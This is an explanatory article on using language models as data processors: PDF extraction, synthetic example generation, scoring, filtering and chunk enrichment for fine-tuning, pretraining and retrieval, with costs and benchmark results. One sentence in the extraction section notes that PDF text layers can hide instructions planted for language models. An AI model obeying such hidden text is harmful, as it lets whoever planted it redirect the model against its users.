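# Using language models to prepare data for fine-tuning, instruction tuning and retrieval

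## What it means to use a language model as a data processor

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its abilities depend heavily on the text people give it, first in training and later in use. Scripts, small classifiers and human annotators used to prepare that text. Since about 2022, teams that adapt a model to their own task or connect it to their own documents have used language models for much of this work. These models extract text from files, write training examples, repair and grade them, and label documents for search. The model that does this work is the processing model, and the model that then trains on the results is the target model. The same model can be both, as it was in some of the earliest work.

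### What each stage consumes

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes a corpus as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Juicer*, a paper on a data-processing system from Alibaba, write the objective as finding the parameters θ that maximise Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ), the summed log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't require tokens to be labelled as part of a question or an answer, so almost any text can be used. The corpora come from web crawls, code repositories, books and academic papers, and contain hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

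Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on examples that pair inputs with desired outputs. It maximises Σ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, sⱼ; θ), where xⱼ is the user's query, sⱼ is an instruction such as "summarize the following text:", and yⱼ is the response. The model learns to produce whatever is in yⱼ, including a wrong number. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) puts SFT data sets at thousands to millions of examples, which is small by pretraining standards. One data set it describes, DISC-Law-SFT, has 295,000 entries from legal work, and its question-answering entries contain a prompt, a response and the legal text that supports the response.

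Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of instruction at once, so that the model follows requests in general. It needs variety more than quantity. Databricks-dolly-15K has just over 15,000 records, but they cover seven kinds of task, including creative writing, summarisation and brainstorming. Without this stage, a model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be useless as an assistant. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that the original GPT-3 usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on without stopping.

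Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not require training the model that answers. The team splits its documents into chunks, the pieces that it indexes and retrieves as units. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question, by embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), or by both. The top few chunks go into the model's context with the question, and the model answers from them. RAG therefore uses documents when the model answers a question. Zhou and colleagues stress that these documents must be authentic and, where the facts change, current. The legal project behind DISC-Law-SFT also keeps such a collection, with more than 800 laws and regulations and 24,000 exam questions.

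A hypothetical compressor manufacturer has 400 service manuals of 30,000 tokens each, 12 million tokens in all. It wants both a fine-tuned assistant that answers technicians the way its best support staff do and a searchable index where anyone can look up an exact torque or service interval. The raw manuals suit neither purpose well. They contain no questions, so there is nothing to fine-tune an assistant on, and their pages are full of running heads, broken lines and phrases like "the unit described above" that make little sense when a chunk is read alone.

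### Operators

A pipeline takes the manuals from one state to the other in steps called operators. Each operator takes in records and outputs records, and may use a rule, a small classifier or a language model to do the work. A record is one row of a table with named fields, such as text, question, answer or score. *DataFlow* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces an operator to three lines of code, which read the input fields from a shared table, transform them and write the result back. Every operator in the framework declares which columns it reads and writes, so the software can check a whole pipeline for missing fields before making any model calls.

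The usual reason to process data with a language model is that the task can't be reduced to matching patterns of characters. A regular expression is enough to delete email addresses, but not to determine whether an answer follows from a passage. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of grading the difficulty of mathematical and financial problems, where rules usually work poorly and model-based operators generally do better with less tuning.

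Such an operator consists mostly of prompt text. Data-Juicer's operator for correcting question-answer pairs against a reference text takes a model name, a system prompt, templates that insert the record's fields into the request, a pattern for parsing the reply, and a number of tries (three by default). The pattern and retries are there because the model may reply in the wrong format. The 2025 version of Data-Juicer can also insert empty records with the right structure to keep a data set intact, which lets a long run finish but leaves blanks that someone has to look for.

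*Semantic Operators* (2024), the paper on the LOTUS query system, formally defines operations that use a language model to process data. Let T be a table, l an instruction in ordinary language and M a model. A filter returns {t ∈ T : l_M(t) = 1}, the records for which the model outputs "true" when it applies the instruction. A map returns l_M(t) for every record. The same instruction with a different model defines a different filter, so the notation includes M as a subscript. For example, "Keep the passages that a technician could act on" has no correct result independent of some model's interpretation. The paper therefore defines correctness for each operator relative to a "gold algorithm". For a filter, this algorithm calls a model, which may be the strongest available, once per record. A method that uses less compute counts as correct if it meets an accuracy target γ, measured against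 the gold algorithm, with probability 1 − δ.

On a fact-checking task with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the optimised program ran 1.7 times faster than the unoptimised one and kept 99.8% of its accuracy. The guarantee is only relative to the strong model's output, so if that model misreads service manuals, the optimised program may misread them in the same way. Under this formalism, operators also differ sharply in the number of model calls they make. A filter over the 400 manuals needs 400 calls, while comparing each manual with every other needs 79,800.

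### The five jobs

Language models do five jobs as operators: extracting, generating, rewriting, scoring and annotating. The table below shows each job applied to an invented record from the manufacturer's collection.

| Job | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | page: "SERVICE MANUAL K-220 Rev. C 41 7.3 Replace the intake fil- ter every 500 h. Dusty sites: 250 h. Torque cover bolts to 9 Nm." | section: 7.3; text: "Replace the intake filter every 500 h. Dusty sites: 250 h. Torque cover bolts to 9 Nm." |
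| Generate | text: the passage from section 7.3 | the same text, with question: "Our K-220 runs in a quarry. How often do I change the intake filter?"; answer: "Every 250 hours. The usual 500-hour interval does not apply at dusty sites." |
| Rewrite | question: "k220 filter how often??"; answer: "500h" | question: "How often does the K-220's intake filter need replacing?"; answer: "Every 500 hours, or every 250 hours at a dusty site." |
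| Score | question: "What torque do the K-220's cover bolts take?"; answer: "12 Nm" | the same question and answer, with score: 1 out of 5; reason: "The passage gives 9 Nm." |
| Annotate | text: the passage from section 7.3 | the same text, with title: "K-220 intake filter, service intervals"; keywords: "air filter, maintenance, dust"; likely question: "When do I replace the air filter?" |

Data-Juicer's *Operator Schemas*, the system's public catalogue, contains working versions of all five. One operator extracts the attributes of a given entity from a text, as one might extract the bolt torque from section 7.3. Extraction should add nothing, and a person can check the output against the original page.

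Generated text is harder to check because generation is meant to add content. The answer about the quarry has to be grounded, meaning that the source text supports it. The support here is good but incomplete, because the manual gives an interval for dusty sites and never mentions quarries. The processing model used general knowledge to treat a quarry as a dusty site. Most technicians would accept that step, though a strict checker might not.

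Rewriting can introduce made-up facts, even though it looks safer because it starts from an existing record and keeps the number of records the same. The rewritten answer in the table contains a figure, 250 hours, that the original answer lacked. The figure is right only because the operator's prompt included the passage. Given the pair alone, the model could only have left the figure out or made one up. Data-Juicer's operator for this job takes a reference text for comparison.

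In scoring, the language model acts as a judge and gives each example a score. A simple rule, such as "drop everything below 4", then removes the low-scoring examples. Keeping these steps separate lets the team change the threshold without scoring the data again. Some operators, such as Data-Juicer's quality filter, combine the two steps anyway.

Annotation leaves the text unchanged and adds something beside it, such as the keywords that another Data-Juicer operator writes. When a team indexes these additions together with a chunk, they are called its enrichment. In the example, the manual uses only "intake filter", while a technician is likely to type "air filter", and the added keywords let the search match the question to the passage. The damage from a bad annotation is harder to notice than the damage from a bad answer, because the chunk turns up for the wrong questions or fails to turn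 up for the right one.

### From Self-Instruct to DataFlow

The practice took its present form in December 2022, when Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to expand a set of 175 handwritten tasks. They prompted it with eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, to produce new instructions, and then used further prompts to produce inputs and outputs for them. They filtered the results with rules, keeping a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity (a measure of shared word sequences) to every earlier one was below 0.7. This yielded 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning on the data raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human annotations, although only 54% of the 200 examples that one author checked were valid in every field. GPT-3 was both the processing model and the target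 model. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a different model for each role. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 examples for under $500, and Meta's small LLaMA 7B model was fine-tuned on them. In blind comparisons rated by five of the authors, the fine-tuned model won 90 of 179 against text-davinci-003, but it also made factual errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

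Language models were soon used to select data as well. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2023), a model wrote instructions to fit existing web documents and then picked the best of the resulting pairs for the next round of fine-tuning. Frameworks made a similar shift more slowly. In September 2023, Data-Juicer had just over 50 operators, which loaded, edited, filtered and deduplicated text. The 2025 version had more than 150, and most of the new ones were model-based. DataFlow, which appeared in December 2025, has nearly 200 operators, most of which call a language model.

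DataFlow sorts its operators by what they do to the table. Generate operators add fields or rows, evaluate operators attach scores or labels, filter operators remove rows, and refine operators change fields without changing the number of rows. The five jobs do not match these classes exactly. For example, writing a title for a chunk counts as generation because it adds a field, although it has more in common with labelling. The table view is still useful for planning a pipeline because it shows where the volume of data will grow. A run that starts with 1,000 records typically grows during generation and shrinks during evaluation and filtering. DataFlow also supplies more than 90 reusable prompt templates and six ready-made pipelines, and Liang and colleagues report gains for target models trained on the pipelines' output.

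They place the two older systems elsewhere, with Data-Juicer under "Filtering / Cleaning", with partial use of language models, and NVIDIA's NeMo Curator under "Large-scale Curation", with minimal use. This comparison comes from a competitor, and its label for Data-Juicer fits the 2023 system but is now out of date. The 2025 version added about 50 operators for synthesis and augmentation across text, images, video and audio, and 25 text operators for fine-tuning and related stages. The current catalogue has 212 operators; 123 edit or transform records and 57 filter them. Its developers now also advertise chunking and deduplication for RAG.

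The description fits NeMo Curator better. NVIDIA offers more than 30 heuristic filters, classifiers that run on GPUs, and exact, fuzzy and semantic deduplication. It reports having used the system on over 8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, about 670,000 times the manufacturer's 12 million. NVIDIA's *About Text Curation* lists generation with language models as one of six processing tasks, but it is an addition to a system built for throughput. With 400 manuals, the manufacturer hardly needs throughput and would do better to choose the framework in which its engineers can most easily read a prompt next to the record it produced.

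Although most operators can call a language model, not every record should go to one. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares several authors with DataFlow, describes a funnel in which the volume of data falls as the capability of the models rises. Rules and databases scan everything first, and large models handle what is left. Generation makes the volume grow again late in the run, but the advice about the early steps is sound. A ten-line script can strip the running heads from the K-220 manual, and a language model might write that script. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data preparation, reports a move towards such hybrids, in which the model writes a program once and the program does the repetitive work. The survey attributes this to the high cost of running a large model over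 everything and to models' continuing tendency to invent things.

### Weights or context

The manufacturer's two projects would start from the same 400 files and could share many operators, but they would use the processed text differently. In fine-tuning, the text changes the model's weights, while in RAG it determines what goes into the model's context when somebody asks a question.

Suppose the processing model misreads the bolt torque as 12 Nm and nobody notices. In a training example, the wrong figure influences the weights along with thousands of other examples, so the assistant may or may not repeat it. Nobody can delete the error once training is over, so the team has to correct the example and train again. In the index, the same error sits in one chunk. Every question that retrieves the chunk gives the assistant the wrong figure, quite possibly with a page reference that makes it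 look trustworthy, until somebody corrects the line. A few thousand training examples can also change how the assistant answers everything, including questions the manuals don't cover, whereas a chunk has no effect until the retriever picks it.

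## How this differs from preparing pretraining data

Much of the research on filtering and rewriting training text concerns pretraining. A team with 400 service manuals can borrow ideas from it, but the methods were developed for roughly a million times as much text. Several of them exist only because it would be too expensive to have a capable model read all of that text.

### What it costs to read everything

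A language model performs about 2 operations (single additions or multiplications) per parameter for each token it reads. Training takes about 6, because it also involves computing how each parameter should change. A processing model with P parameters therefore needs about 2PT operations to read T tokens, and a target model with N parameters needs about 6NTE to train on them for E epochs (passes through the data).

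| Data | Tokens | Reading it once with a 70-billion-parameter model | Training an 8-billion-parameter model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²³ (one epoch) |
| 50,000 examples of 500 tokens | 25 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ (three epochs) |
| The manufacturer's manuals, for RAG | 12 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | no training |

Dividing the first formula by the second gives P/(3NE), the ratio of the compute used for reading to the compute used for training. The number of tokens cancels out. Reading takes 2.9 times as much compute as training in the first row and about the same amount in the second, entirely because the second row has three epochs. The total compute differs far more. On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reading the corpus would take 111 years, while reading the examples would take under two and a half hours. A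 lab could train about three 8-billion-parameter models with the compute needed to read the corpus. Reading the examples roughly doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning, but the total is still very small.

A model writes more slowly than it reads because it produces its output one token at a time. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that REWIRE, a project that used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite web pages, needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 9 million GPU-hours, and the manufacturer's manuals would take about 11 GPU-hours.

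A downstream team can therefore run a large model over every record several times, in separate passes to write an answer, check it against the source and score it. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library built for this, with three quality gates and a log of why each rejected sample failed.

Pretraining teams can't work this way. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin, an open project at Open Athena, finished pretraining its largest model on 5 November 2026, using 18 trillion tokens. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, so the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule above. The team started with 25.25 trillion tokens of raw data. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of it once would have taken 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the training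 itself.

### Rules, deduplication and small classifiers

Marin's pipeline, Datakit, processes documents with tools that take less compute than language models. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives the figures for each stage. The pipeline starts with 152 open data sets, 18.71 billion documents in all, and converts them to one format. Deduplication across the whole collection removes 2.33 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. Decontamination then deletes every document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removes only 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original total, though exact matching misses paraphrases.

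About 23.1 trillion tokens remain. An embedding model sorts the documents into 40 topics, and a quality scorer places each in one of five bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, giving 200 buckets. To decide how much to take from each bucket, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. A low quality score therefore doesn't remove a document by itself. Held considers some messy text useful because a model will encounter plenty of it in the world. Most of the tokens come from a few large producers, such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face, so Datakit inherits whatever filtering they did.

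FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token data set from Hugging Face, is an example of that filtering. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a data set derived from FineWeb, lists FineWeb's steps: extract the text from archived web pages, drop blocklisted addresses, keep pages that a small classifier recognises as English, apply quality and repetition rules, remove near-duplicates, and apply more rules. None of these steps can distinguish a good explanation from a fluent page with little substance.

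FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, adds that judgement without having a large model score every page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then trained a classifier to predict those scores and ran it on the rest of FineWeb. This is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a large one. A threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, a model trained on the smaller set needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final score of a model trained on Matrix, a rival data set.

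The recipe has since spread to other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German. A 70-billion-parameter model labels 500,000 documents, and three small embedding models learn from those labels to score coherence, information value and educational quality. The documents were cut off at 4,096 tokens, so one labelling pass took at most 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.02% of what the same model would need to read 10 trillion tokens. Labelling so few documents makes it practical to use the 70-billion-parameter model, which did better on average than candidates with 27 and 32 billion parameters.

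Distillation can also replace the rules. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) presents a system in which a language model receives raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of web pages, the system produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM, a standard filtered collection, and models trained on them predicted test text better. A cascade of three tiny models, the largest with 68 million parameters, was then trained to imitate the system and agreed with 94.6% of its filtering decisions. Models trained on the cascade's output did better still, and the cascade used little enough compute to build a data set of 17.1 trillion tokens.

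A distilled classifier reproduces only the judgement it was trained on. A page of torque settings is valuable to a technician but might well score poorly for educational quality, so the manufacturer shouldn't run a public web classifier over its manuals. It also doesn't need a classifier, because it has only 400 documents.

### What one example is worth

A team can tolerate less error in a fine-tuning or retrieval set than in a pretraining corpus because each text makes up a larger share of the data. A 500-token text is one twenty-billionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but one fifty-thousandth of a set of 50,000 examples, and the target model trains on it three times. The cascade in Liang disagrees with the large model on 5.4% of filtering decisions. At that rate, about a billion pages of Datakit's raw documents would be disputed, which a pretraining run can tolerate. But about 22 of the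 manufacturer's manuals would be wrongly kept or thrown out, and the assistant would have no information about some technicians' machines.

Filtering also has a different purpose in the two settings. In pretraining, it is mainly a way to make good use of a fixed amount of compute, and its value depends on how much compute there is. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports training Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens selected from three large web data sets. Filtered data clearly beat a random sample on eight tasks. When compute is limited and text is plentiful, each junk page takes the place of a better one. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, with abundant compute and scarce data, and found that not filtering worked best. Large models trained for long enough even benefited from text that the usual filters would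 reject. The two results are compatible, since a lab that has run out of good pages loses nothing by adding poor ones.

Fine-tuning examples still need to be checked, despite that finding. A bad example demonstrates the wrong response to a request, whereas a junk web page in pretraining adds a little noise to a general picture of language. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining uses documents, while post-training (everything that comes after it) uses tasks. A task needs a clear intent and some way to tell whether a response fulfils it, and raw material often lacks both.

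Hall's example is SWE-bench, a set of software tasks that researchers built from public code repositories. They began with just over 90,000 proposed code changes. Only 11,407 had a linked problem report and a changed test, and the researchers could get only 2,294 of those to run. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of the remaining tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. The final selection had 500 tasks, and a later audit found about a sixth of those broken too. A fine-tuning set doesn't have to be as clean as a test set like SWE-bench, but the developers found faults that only careful reading reveals, and no web-scale filter checks for them.

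### How soon a mistake shows

Marin's team started training its model in August 2026 and expected the run to last about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The team changed the data mixture during the run, but nobody can train such a model twice to find out whether one filter helped. Decisions about pretraining data therefore rest on much smaller trial models. Even these take a lot of compute by downstream standards. In each of their main experiments, Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about forty times as many as the fine-tuning run in the table above.

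Small trials can also be misleading. Mohri and colleagues argue that filters which look good at small scale lose their advantage as compute grows.

A fine-tuning team can train the actual target model instead of a stand-in, once with a disputed operator and once without, and compare the results the next day. But after fifty such comparisons on the same test questions, the team has probably started to fit its data to the test.

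### Where the line is blurring

Pretraining teams now also use language models to write training text, which brings their work closer to instruction tuning. They usually do this by rephrasing, in which a model turns a web page into a different kind of document with the same content. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC data set includes two trillion tokens of rephrased text.

Niklaus and colleagues studied what makes rephrasing work. In each experiment, a model rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of web text. The researchers mixed the result in equal parts with original pages, trained a new model on the mixture and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave a score of 13.77. Only one of eight prompts from earlier work clearly beat that score, a prompt for varied question-and-answer pairs (14.58). Paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14. Four new prompts also beat DCLM. With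 these, the model wrote a maths problem with a worked solution (15.31), a table with a question about it (14.83), a list of frequently asked questions (14.45) or a tutorial (14.30).

The size of the processing model mattered surprisingly little. With the maths prompt, Gemma 3 scored 15.31 with 1 billion parameters and 14.76 with 27 billion. Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the gap is too small to safely conclude that small models write better, only that the larger model brought no gain. A version with 270 million parameters was too weak. Models trained on rephrased text alone did worse with all four new prompts, so the original pages were still needed. Poor pages were still worth rewriting. A mix of half rewritten low-quality text and half good originals scored 12.99, against 11.82 for good originals alone.

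Based on these results, the team used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to produce FinePhrase, a data set of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, one twenty-fourth of what REWIRE used.

The manufacturer should be careful with the advice to use a tiny model, because repair procedures need to be complete, while a pretraining corpus can evidently tolerate many unfinished solutions. Variety raised the benchmark averages, and errors barely lowered them. In a sample of 1,000 maths outputs, only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, against 100% for Qwen 3, yet SmolLM2 gave the better target models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen 3's uniformity, since 115 of its outputs opened with identical text.

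*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) goes further and turns the pretraining corpus into instruction data. It starts with about 18 million real questions and requests from chat logs, forums and search engines. A 1-billion-parameter model turned these into templates by replacing specific details with blanks, as in "compare ___ with ___". An embedding model then matched each web document with six templates that it could plausibly fill and answer. A 3-billion-parameter model filled the blanks and assembled the answers. At least 80% of the answer text had to be copied from the document. To save compute, the model wrote only the first and last words of each copied passage, and a script pasted in the rest. A small judge model discarded pairs that scored below 4 out of 5. A 70-billion-parameter model mainly produced training examples for the smaller models, as in FineWeb-Edu.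 The process yielded more than a billion instruction-answer pairs.

The team pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of either these pairs or the original documents. On MixEval, a mixture of question sets, the pairs gave 33.0% accuracy and the documents 24.0%. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the benchmarks all measure responses to requests and the model trained on documents had no instruction tuning, which it would get in practice. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on question-and-answer data from Nemotron-CC, which scored 27.1%. The gap of about six points suggests that the realistic templates and copied answers help. Patel and colleagues don't report how well the models predict ordinary text, and they concede that standard pretraining probably does better there.

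Both projects apply one treatment to every document. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a treatment for each piece of text, which is closer to what a careful human editor does. It splits documents into pieces of up to 1,024 tokens, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the orchestrator, decides whether to drop each piece, keep it unchanged or clean it. Cleaning can involve up to three steps. A 0.6-billion-parameter model can delete worthless lines such as advertisements and menus, and a 4-billion-parameter model can repair broken tables and grammar and add explanations to text that is rich in knowledge. For the last two steps, the orchestrator writes an instruction specific to the piece, such as which table to fix.

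The orchestrator learned from tested plans. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, proposed a plan for each training piece, and the small models carried it out. The large model then checked the results, removed steps that changed almost nothing or damaged the text, and refined instructions that had led to lost or invented facts. This process produced about 300,000 examples.

On a random sample of web text, DataOrchestra raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 37.63 to 39.99 for a target model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 44.79 to 47.66 for one with 7 billion. The best competing method, which filters documents and deletes lines, reached 39.09 and 45.74. Sending every surviving piece through all three cleaning steps gave 39.59 on the smaller model and took 1,236 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 782 × 10¹⁸ for DataOrchestra. About 35% of the pieces needed no cleaning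 because the orchestrator dropped them or left them unchanged.

Even so, the method takes a lot of compute. Training the 0.5-billion-parameter model took only about 60 × 10¹⁸ operations by the six-operation rule, and preparing its data took thirteen times as many. For the 7-billion-parameter model, preparing the data took about 60% as much compute as training. At the same compute per token, curating 10 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, which is 40% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on them and a seventh of what a 70-billion-parameter model would need just to read them. A lab could justify that for a corpus it will use for several models. For the manufacturer, the amount of compute is trivial, and it could use the best available model as the orchestrator.

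### Documents for retrieval

A RAG collection is usually small enough for a large model to process in full, although some indexing methods resend a long document with every chunk, which multiplies the token cost. It otherwise differs from both pretraining and fine-tuning data because the answering model is not trained on it.

If a filter here removes the only page about the K-220's cover bolts, the assistant has nothing to look up. But keeping every document can also reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite an observation by the company EyeLevel.ai that accuracy fell by up to 12% at 100,000 pages when the system relied on embedding similarity alone. Part of the filtering therefore has to wait until a question arrives, when the system can discard irrelevant passages and put the rest in a better order.

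Deduplication also needs more care. Revisions B and C of a service manual may differ in three numbers, and a near-duplicate filter made for web pages might keep either one. Which one it keeps hardly matters in a pretraining corpus, but a team building a retrieval index has to know which revision is current and which machines still need the old one.

The team can correct a chunk at any time, but withdrawing a training document doesn't change models already trained on it. Datakit, for example, downloads its data from the original publishers, so if an author withdraws a document, only later downloads will exclude it.

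A retrieval system can also show indexed text to the user as evidence, which limits how a processing model should alter it. DataOrchestra's added explanations may improve a pretraining corpus, but a technician who saw one under the heading "Service Manual K-220" would take it for the manufacturer's instruction. Enrichment can accompany the passage, but the displayed passage should match the manual.

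## Extracting and cleaning source text

Both of the manufacturer's projects begin by turning 400 PDF files into plain text. *Data-Prep-Kit* (Wood, Lublinsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAG pipeline that converts PDFs before removing duplicates, checking quality, splitting the text into chunks and computing embeddings. Fine-tuning also starts with conversion. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of building training examples from textbooks, and converts every PDF with MinerU so that all the methods work from the same text. A conversion error can therefore reach both the assistant and the index.

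### From page to text

A PDF exported from a word processor usually has a text layer, which stores the characters and their positions on the page. A rule-based parser such as PyMuPDF copies them out. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), PyMuPDF is fast but fails on scans without a text layer. PyMuPDF also has to infer structure from the positions. In *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026), it scored 0.98 for text accuracy but only 79% for the completeness of its table detection. The text layer can also contain words hidden from readers, including instructions planted for language models.

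A layout pipeline uses one model to mark the regions of the page, such as headings, columns and tables, and others to convert each region to text. On scans, this requires optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into characters. Docling works this way and can use Tesseract, a long-established OCR program. MinerU began as a pipeline of separate models, but version 2.5 finds and transcribes the regions with a single vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

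Other vision-language models transcribe a whole page at once. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) describe one with 7 billion parameters in *olmOCR 2*. They first fine-tuned it on 267,962 transcribed pages. Then a larger model recreated 2,186 real pages as HTML, and a program derived 30,381 pass-or-fail tests from the HTML. A test might check that a transcription omits a running head or that it places one table cell above another. The 7-billion-parameter model transcribed each page 28 times, and its reward for each transcription was the share of tests passed. Mistakes in the recreated pages did not invalidate the tests, because the model transcribed images of those pages rather than the originals. Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) report in *The olmOCR Project* that the Allen Institute for AI has since run olmOCR on more than 100 million PDFs to prepare pretraining data.

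### Accuracy and cost per page

Two recent benchmarks report both scores and costs. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tested 21 parsers on 451 tables from scientific papers, with a language model grading each result from 0 to 10. The grades had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for TEDS, the usual structural measure. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 44 configurations from 0 to 100 on 4,317 business and government pages.

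| System | Approach | Benchmark | Score | Cost or time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF4LLM | rules | Horn and Keuper | 5.25 | 0.3 seconds, no GPU |
| olmOCR-2 | whole-page model | Horn and Keuper | 4.05 | 15 seconds, consumer GPU |
| LightOnOCR-2 | whole-page model | Horn and Keuper | 9.08 | 18 seconds, consumer GPU |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general model | Horn and Keuper | 9.50 | $0.006 |
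| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | commercial parser | Doulcet and colleagues | 84.6 | $0.004 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | commercial parser | Doulcet and colleagues | 90.1 | $0.028 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | general model | Doulcet and colleagues | 84.2 | $0.027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general model | Doulcet and colleagues | 85.7 | $0.065 |

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse. LlamaParse's best configuration scores 4.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 overall, and about three of those points come from charts. The two are nearly level on tables, at 94.6 and 94.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead on plain text.

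The results for olmOCR-2 are a reason to be cautious about developers' own benchmarks. It scored 82.4 overall and 84.9 on tables on the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark, ahead of MinerU 2.5.4 (75.2 overall) and Marker (76.1), another layout pipeline. But the institute had trained it on tests of the same kind, and Horn and Keuper found that it often left tables out altogether. It still has a cost advantage, at under $200 per million pages by the institute's figures.

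The manufacturer has 24,000 pages, assuming about 500 tokens a page. PyMuPDF4LLM would need about two hours on an ordinary processor, LlamaParse's cheapest setting would cost $96, and Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $1,560. The company can afford any of these, so it should choose the one that best suits its documents.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a photographed or otherwise recaptured version. TeleOCR, a specialised layout pipeline, scored highest on clean pages (87.2), and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest on recaptured ones (75.7). From clean to recaptured pages, scores fell by an average of 14.2 points for layout pipelines and 9.3 for general models. For the manufacturer, rule-based extraction is enough for running prose in PDFs with a good text layer. Complex tables justify a vision-language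 model or a strong specialised parser, and a large general model is the better choice for photographs of oily workshop copies. Web pages rarely need these tools because their text is already in the HTML.

### Visible garbage and fluent errors

A conventional parser usually makes errors that a person can see, such as leaving "fil- ter" broken across a line, running two columns together or outputting stray symbols. A vision-language model predicts likely text, so its errors can look normal.

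On one page in ParseBench-2, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that wasn't there. An older metric gave both this output and a correct transcription 98.6, while ParseBench-2 gave the output 58.7 and the correct transcription 100. ParseBench-2's main scores are min(m, c), where m measures how much of the content the parser recovered and c is 1 minus the penalties for detected errors, so a serious mistake lowers the score even if the rest of a long page is correct. An early version of olmOCR also invented text when given blank pages, because a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug, but olmOCR's benchmark score stayed at 78.5 because the benchmark hadn't detected the problem.

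Omissions are just as hard to notice in the output. HunyuanOCR dropped a $3,845.00 total from a medical bill and widened the neighbouring cell to fill the gap. For a service manual, changed digits are worse than omissions. GLM-OCR changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370, although the same page gave the correct amount in words.

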